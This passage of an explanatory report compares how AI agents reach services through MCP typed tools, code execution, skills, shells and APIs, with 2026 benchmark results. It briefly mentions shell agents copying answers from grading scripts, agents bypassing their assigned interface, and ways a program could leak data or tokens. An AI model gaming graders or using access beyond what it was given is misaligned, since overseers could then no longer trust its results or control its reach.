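The resulting 98.7% saving became widely known, but it comes from an illustration, not a benchmark. Anthropic doesn't itemise the 150,000 tokens or report how often an agent completed the task with either method. At 950 tokens per tool, 150,000 tokens would be about 158 tools and 2,000 would be about two, the number the transcript job needs. The percentage therefore depends mainly on how many unneeded tools the agent started with. If it started with ten tools, or 9,500 tokens, going down to 2,000 would save 79%. Anthropic also calls the 98.7% a saving in time and cost, but both also depend on how much the model writes, and providers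 charge more for output than for input.

### Tool search

With tool search, the harness shows the model tool definitions as it needs them instead of all at the start. In Anthropic's version, the developer sends all the definitions to the API but marks most of them `defer_loading: true`. The model initially sees only a search tool and a few tools it uses often. If it needs to do something on GitHub, for example, it searches for "github", and the API adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context. The search can match text patterns, rank tools by keywords, or use a method the developer supplies.

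In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, tool search cuts the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though the figures give 89%. In the company's internal tests with large tool catalogs, tool search also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that it already handled long tool lists better.

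An agent can miss a tool if its description doesn't contain the words the model searches for, so Anthropic advises developers to use names like `search_customer_orders` instead of `query_db_orders`. Searching also takes extra time and helps little when a catalog has fewer than ten tools.

Tool search doesn't change what an agent can express in one call or what its tools can reach. It may still increase the agent's reach in practice, because deployers have less reason to leave out a server when unused tool definitions don't take up context.

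### Programmatic tool calling

Programmatic tool calling, already shown with the invoice job, deals with the cost of results. In Anthropic's version, the developer adds a code execution tool and states for each typed tool whether programs may call it:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "Return all invoices with the given status.",
  "input_schema": {"...": "..."},
  "allowed_callers": ["code_execution_20250825"]
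}
```

The API turns each of these tools into a Python function and runs the model's program in a sandbox. When the program pauses at `list_invoices(status="overdue")`, the developer's application receives a request that looks almost like an ordinary tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "input": {"status": "overdue"},
  "caller": {"type": "code_execution_20250825", "tool_id": "srvtoolu_abc"}
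}
```

Because the request has a `caller` field, the API gives the returned invoices to the waiting program instead of to the model. A program can also start several calls at once. In Anthropic's budget check, the program requests the expenses of all 20 employees together.

The developer can use `allowed_callers` to restrict which tools the program can call. If programs can't call `send_email`, the agent can still fetch and sort the invoices in code, but the model has to request each email directly, and the harness can show it to the user before sending it.

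The method lets the agent express more complex operations but doesn't give it access to anything new, as long as the sandbox has no other connections. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, it reduced token use by 37%, a smaller saving than the transcript example might suggest.

### Tools as code files

Anthropic's post on the transcript job described a further variant, in which each MCP tool becomes a file that the agent can read. A folder named `servers` holds one folder per server, with one file per tool. For the accounting company, the file for listing invoices might contain this TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types:

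```ts
// servers/accounting/listInvoices.ts
interface Input { status: "paid" | "open" | "overdue" }

/* Return all invoices with the given status. */
export async function listInvoices(input: Input) {
  return callMCPTool("accounting__list_invoices", input);
}
```

The agent lists the folders, opens the files that look relevant and writes a program that imports their functions. Files it never opens add nothing to the context. This approach combines the benefits of tool search and programmatic calling, and coding agents already handle ordinary files well.

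Because the data moves between tools in code, the harness can also hide parts of it from the model. Anthropic describes a client that replaces customers' email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the data reaches the model. When the program passes a placeholder to another tool, the client restores the real value. The agent could then copy a contact list into Salesforce without exposing the customers' email addresses or phone numbers to the model.

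The agent can keep intermediate results in files and save a working program as a function to reuse later. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) called the proposal "very solid" but noted that Anthropic had published no code for it. Each developer had to build the system, including a secure place to run the programs, and Anthropic acknowledged that direct tool calls avoid this work.

What a program can access depends on where it runs. In a closed sandbox, it can use the connected tools and its own working files. If a coding agent runs the same program in the shell on a user's laptop, the program can also access whatever that shell can.

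### Code Mode

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes a similar system built for Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs on its worldwide network. The harness fetches tool definitions from the connected MCP servers and translates them into TypeScript functions with comments. The model gets a single tool, which runs a program that can call those functions.

Cloudflare runs each program in an isolate, a small JavaScript environment that starts in a few milliseconds and is discarded afterwards. The isolate has no internet access. When the program calls a tool, the call goes to a supervisor outside the isolate, which adds the access token and forwards the request to the MCP server. The program never holds the token, so the model can't write code that leaks it.

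Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing code than at calling tools because they have seen far more code in training. The CodeAct experiments only partly support this, since Python's clearest gains came when the model had to combine several tools. Their other argument, that with code the model doesn't have to copy one tool's output into the next call, fits those results better.

The first version of Code Mode still put the whole translated API into the context, so it saved tokens mainly on tool results. It also didn't change what the agent could access, which could be more than "no internet access" suggests. In Varda and Pai's example, the connected server has a tool that fetches any web address. A program in the isolate has no network connection of its own, but it could use this tool to send data out as part of an address.

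Cloudflare next applied the technique to its entire API, releasing an MCP server for it in February 2026 (Carey, *Code Mode*). The API has more than 2,500 endpoints, or separate operations that a program can request (Tomé and Curry, *Code Mode*). The server offers two tools, one for searching the API and one for running code against it, which together take up about 1,000 tokens. At 950 tokens each, 2,500 separate tools would need about 2.4 million tokens, more than twice what a million-token context window can hold.

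This catalog contains two tools, but an agent can use them to change anything in a Cloudflare account that its login permits, so the login's permissions are a better guide to what the agent can do than the list of tools.

### Agent Skills

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on October 16, 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that explain how to do a certain kind of work. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a name and a short description. A skill for the invoice job could look like this:

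```markdown
---
name: overdue-invoices
description: Find large overdue invoices and draft payment reminders.
---
1. Run scripts/largest_overdue.py to list the three largest invoices.
2. Read references/tone.md before writing to a customer.
3. Show the drafts to the user before sending them.
```

The agent at first sees only the name and description. When a request matches, it opens the rest of the file, then any other files it needs. OpenAI adopted the format within two months. Codex CLI's instructions, which Willison published, tell its model to read "only enough to follow the workflow" and to run existing scripts instead of retyping them. Anthropic has since made the format an open standard, according to kau.sh.

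Skills save context the same way tool search does, but they contain know-how rather than connections. A skill gives the agent no new permissions, and the agent follows the skill's instructions using tools it already has. A model can therefore ignore the third step above and still send the emails, whereas a missing `send_email` function would prevent it from sending them.

The skills format assumes that the agent can read files and run scripts. Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, traced skills to the realisation that "bash + filesystem were all we needed". A skill doesn't extend the reach of a coding agent that already has a shell. But a company that gives an agent a shell so that it can use skills greatly extends the agent's reach, unless it sandboxes the shell.

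### Do command-line programs make MCP unnecessary?

Many services already have a command-line interface (CLI), a program that people operate by typing commands. GitHub's is called `gh`. An agent with a shell can run these programs directly, and some developers concluded that such an agent doesn't need MCP.

In July 2025, Ronacher (2025) complained in *Tools* that MCP used too much context and that its tools were hard to combine, since the model had to carry each tool's output to the next. Ronacher suggested completing the same GitHub task with the MCP server and then with `gh`, and expected `gh` to use far less context. A month later, Zechner (2025) wrote that many MCP servers could have been CLI calls and gave GitHub's as an example.

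Willison reached the same view for coding agents. By October 2025 he had stopped using MCP with them, preferring CLI programs and code libraries, and he suggested in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (Willison, 2025) that skills might matter more. In February 2026 he repeated that a CLI offers more functionality "for a lot less token spend", as quoted in gu-log's *Simon Willison* (2026).

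Later that month Eric Holmes went further in an essay excerpted in Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026). He argued that MCP had no real-world benefit, because models had learned command-line programs from millions of manual pages and scripts. In March, Perplexity's chief technology officer said that the AI search company was moving away from MCP internally, citing MCP's use of context and authentication difficulties. Descope, which sells authentication software, points out that Perplexity still maintains a public MCP server.

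chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) concedes much of this. It recommends a CLI whenever the model knows the program from training, and considers most local MCP servers unnecessary. Its author's own employer had skipped MCP and written simple wrappers around the APIs it used, as one would expect of a company with a single agent to connect.

But a company's private CLI is as unfamiliar to the model as a private MCP server. The agent has to read its help text, which contains the same information as a tool definition, and may need several turns to find the right command. A CLI lets the agent load this text only when needed, but tool search, which Anthropic had released three months before Holmes's essay, does the same for MCP tool definitions. The argument that MCP uses too much context was strong when clients loaded every definition, but it is much weaker for clients that load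 them on demand.

The stronger replies concern authentication. To use `gh`, someone has to sign in on the machine where the agent's shell runs. The agent can then do anything the login permits, and the command `gh auth token` prints the key. With a remote MCP server, the keys to the underlying service can stay on the server. Each employee signs in to the MCP server separately, and when someone leaves, the company revokes one token, as chrlschn.dev explains. The server can also record which tools people's agents use and where they fail. In June 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a comment by Sean Lynch, who saw MCP's real value in keeping the login outside the agent's context window and possibly outside the harness.

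This separation depends on the setup. The client still holds a token for the MCP server, and if it stores that token on a laptop where the agent has a shell, the agent may be able to read it.

An MCP server may list different tools for different users, depending on what their login allows, so an assistant could get `list_invoices` without `send_email`. A CLI can be just as restricted if the service issues keys with limited rights, as GitHub does. If a service has only one kind of key, its CLI can do everything the key allows, while an MCP server can withhold the key from the assistant and offer only a few operations.

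Some users also can't use a command-line program, because an assistant in a phone app often has no shell to install one in, and many services don't offer one. david.coffee's *I Still Prefer MCP Over Skills* objects to a future in which every integration needs its own command-line program and a written manual.

At a 2026 conference on MCP, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who helps maintain the protocol, said of MCP and command-line tools that "you clearly want both," according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?* Cooper pointed out that bash is itself a programming language, so running tools as shell commands and calling them as functions are versions of the same idea. Cooper thinks MCP helps mainly by making developers consider what a model should be able to do with a service, instead of exposing every operation in its API.

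### Practice in late 2026

Agents tend to use a shell and familiar CLI programs on a programmer's own machine, and MCP for a company's shared and remote services. Haldar's *Skills, CLIs, and MCP* describes a common arrangement in which one team runs the official MCP servers for the whole company and other teams build agents that connect to them. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 servers. An administrator can now authorise one for a whole organisation, and employees then get access through their normal work login.

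MCP is increasingly hidden from the model. Cloudflare sells portals that combine a company's MCP servers behind one address. Code Mode has been on by default in these portals since March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026). A client that connects in this mode gets a code tool in place of the full list of tools, and the model writes JavaScript to call the typed tools that the servers still offer.

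The protocol's maintainers are also working on a way to transfer files, which agents increasingly need to do. Delimarsky and St. Charles (2026) presented an early design on November 10 in *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP*. To upload a file, the client sends the MCP server only a description of it and receives a kind of ticket. The client then sends the file directly to storage.

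## 2026: typed tools and the shell compared in controlled experiments

The dispute over MCP and command-line programs rested largely on individual developers' experience. In 2026, several research groups ran experiments in which the same model did the same tasks through different interfaces. Some of these experiments can separate the effect of a shell's greater expressiveness from the effect of its greater reach.

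### Five interfaces for office work

In the broadest comparison, Mak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 654 office tasks. Each model did every task through five interfaces: typed tools alone, typed tools plus bash, bash alone, bash with a folder to save scripts for later tasks, and programs that call the typed tools.

Of these tasks, 174 come from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. The agent works with the company's code, files, messages and project plans, and can message 17 coworkers simulated by another model. One task is screening résumés from the file server against hiring requirements posted in the chat. The benchmark came without typed tools, so the researchers wrote 60. The other 480 tasks come from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and comes with 20 typed tools. Its tasks include reviewing contracts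 and valuing companies in a spreadsheet.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Opus 4.8 and the second is for GPT-5.5. Scores include partial credit, and token counts and costs are averages per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany: score | Tokens (thousands) | Cost | APEX-Agents: score | Tokens (thousands) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% / 45.3% | 945 / 465 | $1.20 / $0.66 | 41.1% / 39.8% | 397 / 328 | $0.73 / $0.52 |
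| Typed tools and bash | 67.2% / 66.3% | 569 / 508 | $0.55 / $0.60 | 47.2% / 45.5% | 396 / 257 | $0.60 / $0.42 |
| Bash | 69.4% / 67.1% | 264 / 377 | $0.37 / $0.56 | 48.5% / 44.6% | 215 / 176 | $0.48 / $0.40 |
| Bash and saved scripts | 67.1% / 66.4% | 249 / 436 | $0.35 / $0.61 | 46.9% / 45.9% | 237 / 228 | $0.50 / $0.44 |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 406 / 242 | $0.64 / $0.54 | 40.1% / 37.8% | 337 / 256 | $0.61 / $0.48 |

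Bash alone beat typed tools for both models on both benchmarks, and it cost less in all four cases. On TheAgentCompany, it roughly doubled the share of tasks agents solved completely, from about 25% to about 49%. On APEX-Agents, that share rose only from about 24% to 29%.

Agents that already had bash gained nothing measurable from the typed tools. Adding them changed the average score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents, and both confidence intervals include zero. Saving scripts for later tasks didn't raise the score either. The experiment measured only quality, cost and time, not whether typed tools made the agents easier to supervise. The researchers had blocked some shortcuts that shell agents took during development, such as copying answers from the grading scripts.

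The interface mattered most in software engineering and hardly at all in corporate law, where all five interfaces had similar scores. Agents on APEX-Agents mostly failed because they omitted a requirement, misapplied a professional rule or got a number wrong, whichever interface they used.

### Combining calls or reaching more operations

The programs in this experiment had the same reach as the typed calls and differed only in expressiveness, while bash extended the reach as well. This splits the advantage of bash over typed calls into two steps:

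| Change of interface | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| From typed calls to programs over the same tools | +3.5 points (0.8 to 6.2) | −1.5 points (−3.9 to 0.9) |
| From those programs to bash | +21.2 points (17.0 to 25.5) | +7.7 points (5.2 to 10.2) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. On this evidence, the ability to combine calls explains about a seventh of the gain on TheAgentCompany and none of the gain on APEX-Agents. The 3.5 points came almost entirely from Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same with programs as with single calls.

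However, the programs may have been a poor test of whether combining calls helps. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of them ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of typed calls, and these failures could have hidden a benefit. But on APEX-Agents, 86.2% of the programs succeeded and scores still did not improve. The median program also made only two typed calls, so there was little combining to test. On the APEX-Agents tasks that took the most typed calls, programs did slightly better on average than single calls, so they might help more with longer work.

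The 21.2 points are also hard to interpret because they depend on what the researchers left out of the catalog. Of the 15 saved scripts that agents used most on TheAgentCompany, five had no close equivalent among the typed tools, including one that read text from scanned PDFs. But the most popular scripts worked with the same file and chat services as the catalog's tools. Models' training data also contains far more bash than Python restricted to an unfamiliar set of functions, so part of the 21.2 points may come from familiarity with bash.

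A cleaner test comes from Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They ran 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for accounting and stock. They compared agents with typed tools from publicly available MCP servers, agents with a browser, and agents with a terminal. Then they added a fourth agent whose only tool, `api_call`, sends one request to the platform. On the accounting system from the invoice example, such a call might look like this:

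```python
api_call(method="DELETE", path="/invoices/1047")
```

The agent can make any request that the platform's API accepts, even one with no dedicated tool, such as deleting an invoice. But it has no shell, files or loops, and it has to make its requests one at a time. Its reach is close to the terminal's, but it has little more expressiveness than typed calls.

| Interface | Success, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost | Success, Opus 4.6 | Cost |
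|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed catalog | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

Agents with the single API tool outperformed those with the catalog and matched those with the terminal, at a fraction of the cost of either. The browser agents also matched the terminal agents, although they worked mostly by single clicks and keystrokes. Since neither interface let an agent combine operations much, the catalog's main weakness on these tasks must have been the limited range of operations it offered.

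Many of the typed agents' failures were unavoidable because the catalogs lacked the necessary tools. The ServiceNow catalog had 83 tools but none for ordering an item or reading a dashboard, and it lacked the tools for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Across all three platforms, the catalogs didn't support the task types of 285 of the 729 tasks. Comparing the results with and without those tasks shows that they account for two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the catalog and the terminal, depending on the model.

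The rest of the gap comes from tasks that the typed agents could have done in principle. Bechard and colleagues attribute much of it to missing fields. A tool for reporting an IT incident might accept only a handful of fields when the platform accepts dozens, so an agent that needs one of the others can't set it.

Better catalogs would narrow the gap. ERPNext had only seven tools, but they could create, read and update any type of record. On the ERPNext tasks that the catalog supported, the terminal led typed tools by just 3 to 8 points, a much smaller lead than it had over the catalog of 83 narrow tools. Broader tools cover more tasks, but they also restrict the agent less.

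These tasks were simple enough that agents could finish most of them with a few requests. To update several hundred records, an agent would need several hundred calls with `api_call`, but could use a single loop in a shell. Combining calls should therefore matter more in bulk work, as it did in the CodeAct experiments, whose tasks required several tools.

### The same functions as JSON and as code

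Other experiments keep the available operations the same and change only how the model writes its calls to them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared JSON calls with short Python programs on 309 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call functions correctly. They tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

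The functions were stubs that did no real work. When a model called the function for the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5, it got back those two numbers instead of the area. The test therefore measures whether a model can pick the right function and fill in its arguments, but not whether it would finish a real job.

Programs matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, raising their average accuracy from 78.0% to 82.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each. Most of the other gains were small compared with each result's margin of error, which was about four or five points.

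The other three models did far worse with programs:

| Model | JSON | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini all wrote the two characters `\n` where a program needed a line break, and Python rejected the result. Their failures lowered the average for programs across all 14 models to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for JSON. Patel and colleagues describe the three as older models and conclude that success with programs depends on a model's generation. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't make this mistake.

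On 52 additional items, the model had to use the result of one call in the next, for example to find the circumference of a circle and then use it as the side of a square. Programs did better for six models and JSON for seven, even though this seems like the kind of work that best suits programs. The stubs weaken this test too, because the circle function returned only the radius and the model had to calculate the circumference itself before making the second call.

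Programs had a clearer advantage when a task required many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could list up to 70 calls in one JSON reply but began leaving some out at 72, and it failed every item with 100. When it wrote programs instead, it succeeded at 100 because it could use a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 calls in JSON, so the limit depends on the model rather than the format.

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared two ways of giving agents the same operations, as named tools in the style of MCP or as text commands. The commands looked like a shell's, but the agent couldn't join them with pipes or run anything else. Six models used both versions in a simulated household, an online shop and a set of science experiments.

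Commands scored higher than named tools in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and named tools scored higher in the other eight. The largest difference was for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, which scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with named tools in the household environment. In the shop environment, the same model did better with named tools, 64.4% to 59.5%. Format can matter a great deal for a particular model, but these results give no reason to expect either format to work better in general. Most of the models were small or no longer current, so the differences may be smaller for the leading models of late 2026.

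### Do coding agents still benefit from special tools?

The success of mini-SWE-agent left open whether special commands still help newer models when everything else stays the same. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 65 software problems chosen from a newer benchmark designed to avoid leaked solutions. It compared six sets of tools that allowed roughly the same operations. Three models tried every problem ten times with each set, a total of 11,700 runs.

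For any given model, the average solve rate was similar with all six. The sets differed more in how reliably an agent could solve the same problem again. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $c$ is the number that succeeded, and the result is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random all succeeded. If an agent solves a problem in eight of ten attempts, its solve rate is 80%, but its pass⁵ is only 56/252, or 22%.

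Adding four typed tools to bash, for searching, viewing, editing and creating files, made all three models more consistent:

| Model | pass⁹ with bash alone | pass⁹ with bash and typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% |

The weakest model, Qwen, gained the most from the typed tools, probably because it made fewer errors when editing files. With bash alone, it left a file broken 1.64 times per run on average, compared with 0.19 times with the typed tools. The two stronger models rarely broke files even with bash alone. This supports the view of mini-SWE-agent's developers that better models need special commands less, although the benefit of typed tools hadn't disappeared completely.

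The stronger models, Kimi and Claude, also took more turns and used more tokens with the typed tools. They often put several operations into one bash command, but the typed setup had a separate tool for each operation.

By contrast, when the model could act only by writing Python, it took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens than with bash, with similar solve rates. Mak and colleagues saw the same pattern when models wrote programs that called typed tools. The programs used between 15% and 57% fewer tokens than single calls but seldom raised the score. Combining operations in code therefore seems to save money more reliably than it improves results. Qwen was also less consistent with Python alone, where its pass⁹ was 0.2%, compared with 2.0% with bash.

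The savings also depend on the product. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI with their normal tools, with bash alone and with code execution alone. On SWE-bench problems, switching to code execution had a statistically significant effect on Codex's cost (p = 2.0 × 10⁻⁹) but not on Claude Code's (p = 0.12). Patel and colleagues report that allowing only code changed success rates by less than three percentage points. The two products ran different models, so either the harness or the model could explain the difference.

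### When SQL beat bash

A more specialised tool had its clearest advantage on questions about structured data. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, January 2026) compared three agents that answered questions about issues and code changes on GitHub, such as how many open issues mention security. One agent queried a database in SQL. Another used a shell to search the same data in about 68,000 files, and the third had only simple tools for searching and reading those files.

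| Agent | Correct answers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The bash agent wrote elaborate commands but gave fewer correct answers than the agent with simple file tools, partly because the shell software was slow with so many files and some commands timed out. Five of the benchmark's questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and the benchmark sometimes marked the bash agent's valid results as errors. The gap narrowed considerably after the testers fixed these problems.

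An agent with both bash and SQL was then the most reliable. It answered with a database query and checked the result by searching the files, which took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. Mak and colleagues found no such benefit from adding typed tools to bash, but their catalog mostly duplicated what the shell could already do. A database gives the agent a fast way to filter, count and join thousands of records, which a folder of files does not.

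This result supports choosing a tool that suits the data, but it is weak evidence for narrow tools in general, because SQL is so expressive. Vercel's d0 also paired a shell with SQL.

### Costs vary more with the harness

Developers who argued against MCP often cited its token use, which one widely shared estimate put at 35 times that of equivalent command-line tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one small job on GitHub: find an issue, create a branch, apply and commit a prepared change, open a request to merge it, and count the files in a folder. The tests used seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination.

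In 13 cases, the same model in the same harness completed the job both with GitHub's MCP server and with command-line programs. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line programs, with a median of 0.93. A developer who had tried only one of these combinations could have concluded that MCP used far more tokens or less than half as many. Each interface failed in three of 19 runs.

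The harness made a more consistent difference. With command-line programs alone, the median number of tokens ranged from 14,660 in pi, a deliberately minimal harness, to 410,797 in Claude Code, which sends 27 built-in tool definitions with every request even when no MCP server is connected. When a harness loads MCP tool definitions may also matter. Hermes loads the server's 44 definitions only when the model requests them. With MCP, it used a median of about 71,000 tokens, compared with about 217,000 for the four harnesses that send the full list every time. These harnesses differ in many other ways, and most combinations ran only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

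The agents also often ignored their assigned interface. If an agent had an MCP server and a working login for GitHub's command-line program, it might use either. Alier Forment and colleagues therefore removed the login from the shell in the MCP runs and recorded every tool call. Without such precautions, a comparison of the two interfaces may measure a mixture of both.

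## Why products keep adding general tools

The experiments of 2026 don't show that a shell is better for every kind of work. But companies have put general tools into agents for accountants, marketers and other office workers, so test scores can't be their only reason.

### What people install

The best measurement of the trend comes from Stein, who searched for MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, a public directory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filtered out documentation and unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude also classified each server as narrow or general-purpose, depending on whether it gives access to a constrained or an unconstrained environment. For 3,854 of the servers, Stein could add monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main sources of JavaScript and Python packages.

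Between November 2024 and February 2026, general-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, but their share of published servers stayed near 21%. Downloads can shift this way without a similar shift in publishing because one good browser server can serve everybody, while each company's API needs its own server.

Action tools, which can change something, rose more steeply, from 27% to 65% of downloads. The two rises are closely linked, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools. At first the growth in action tools came mainly from connectors to particular programs, and later it came from tools that control a browser, a phone or a desktop.

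The download numbers measure installations rather than calls, and they leave out servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out. The action figures count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with 20 tools weighs 20 times as much as a server with one.

The label "general-purpose" is also uncertain. Six human raters agreed with Claude on 72% of servers, with a kappa of 0.3, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because about four in five servers are narrow, two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on two thirds of them. If Claude mislabelled even one very popular server, the whole series could shift.

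The study also leaves out the shells built into coding agents such as Claude Code, because users don't need to install them from an MCP server. The figures therefore mainly track browser and desktop control, and probably understate how much agents use general tools. A nine-point rise in such data is weak evidence by itself, but the products that companies released in 2026 also suggest a shift toward general tools.

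### Work that nobody listed

Anthropic expected programmers to use Claude Code for programming, but they also "quickly began using it for almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes the same pattern inside the company, where marketing and data teams started using the coding agent instead of the chat interface.

Anthropic responded with Cowork, which it released as a preview on January 12, 2026. The user gives the agent access to a folder and asks it to make, for example, a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots or a first draft of a report from scattered notes. Cowork is built on the same foundations as Claude Code. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) writes that he had long considered Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", because running code and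 terminal commands covers almost anything people do on a computer.

OpenAI reached a similar view of Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the product, told Kahn (2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*) that the agent is a model and a harness that gives it access to files, and that "There's very little that is specific to coding." Code can operate other software, for example to build a financial model from figures in many documents. No tool maker would have listed that operation in advance, because the documents differ each time.

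Companies add screen control so that agents can use programs with no usable API. Google added it as a fallback for AppFunctions. Directions on Microsoft's *Enhancements Could Break Down Agent Adoption Barriers* (2026) describes how Microsoft added it to Copilot Studio, its agent builder.

However, many unforeseen requests only combine existing operations. Suppose a manager asks which customers pay late mostly in December. Nobody would have written a tool for that question, but a program that calls `list_invoices` and groups the results by month can answer it without access to anything else. When a request needs a new operation, a single tool for calling the platform's API may be enough. Such a tool performed as well as a full terminal in the tests on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext.

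General tools haven't made specific ones redundant. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI expanded Codex for office work in June 2026, it added plugins that connect 62 business applications, including Salesforce and Snowflake, and come with 110 skills. A shell can send a request to Salesforce, but somebody still has to arrange the login and explain what the company's fields mean. The variety of work is a stronger reason to have a general tool as a fallback than to do without a catalog of specific tools.

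### Tools that need upkeep

Someone has to maintain each typed tool. When the accounting program adds a field or renames a status, the company has to update `list_invoices`. Many tools also contain a guess about where the model needs help, and that guess can go out of date. Vercel's engineers had to readjust d0's tools for each new model before they replaced most of them with a shell.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in the history of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, and this "always helps in the short term". In the long run, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress. Sutton argues that the breakthrough then comes from search and learning, which are general methods that use growing computing power.

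Chess is the best-known example. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

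SWE-agent's commands fit this account, since they helped considerably in 2024 and the same group dropped them a year later.

Copilot Studio went through a similar change. Its standard harness uses topics, which are hand-designed conversation paths with trigger phrases and branches. In 2026 Microsoft added a second harness, taken from its coding agent GitHub Copilot. The maker describes the agent in ordinary language and writes skills, and the harness determines when to use them (Pentyala, 2026, *Copilot Studio harnesses*). The agent can run Python, JavaScript and Bash in its container (powerplatstack, *Copilot Studio's New Harness*). Microsoft has since renamed the new harness the Microsoft Copilot harness.

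This saves the work of drawing every branch, but a skill can go out of date too. If the company changes its rules for reminders, someone has to rewrite the instructions. A model may also misread an instruction, which can't happen with a fixed branch.

Sutton's lesson only partly applies to tools. It concerns methods that improve with more computation, while a shell is a decades-old human design that becomes more useful only as the models using it improve. More importantly, companies often write typed tools to limit the agent, not to help it. A model that searches better may no longer need a special search command, but that doesn't remove the reason for capping refunds.

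The short term also matters more to a company than to a history of research. Microsoft's *New and improved* describes the coding harness as suited to complex, reasoning-heavy processes and the standard one as suited to "structured, predictable agent scenarios". Cost is another reason to keep both. Overfield, in *Copilot Studio's new harness plans its own steps*, attributes the new harness's higher price to this planning. A fixed path costs less to run because the company doesn't pay for a model to work out the steps again for every customer.

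### What models practise on

AI companies train their models on some tools much more than on others. Anthropic publishes schemas for five tools that run on the developer's side: a shell, a text editor, a memory tool, a desktop control tool and a browser tool. It calls these schemas "trained-in" because it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact tools. For the same reason, it advises developers to use them instead of building their own equivalents.

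Such training favours tools that are the same everywhere. A laboratory can have its model practise bash as often as it likes, and every customer with a shell benefits, but it can't do this for `list_invoices`, which exists at only one company. A company that relies on a shell therefore gets improvements with each new model without doing anything, while the model gets better at using the company's private tools only as its general skill at calling functions improves.

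OpenAI has also made the shell easier to adopt. In March 2026 it described a shell tool and hosted container it had added to its API, so that developers no longer had to build their own environment for running commands. The container has its own files and restricted network access.

But laboratories choose what to train on. In 2023 they chose JSON function calls, and models became good at those too. Anthropic's list of trained tools also includes a text editor and a memory tool, which are much narrower than a shell. Training on shells may be as much a result of their popularity as a cause of it. Products use shells, so laboratories train models on them, which makes shells more attractive for the next product.

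Familiarity also seems to be only a partial explanation. Shi, Pang and Li tested models with the same operations presented as shell-like commands and as named tools, and neither format was better overall. If models were generally much better with anything that looks like a shell, they should have done better with the commands.

### Agents that write the missing tool

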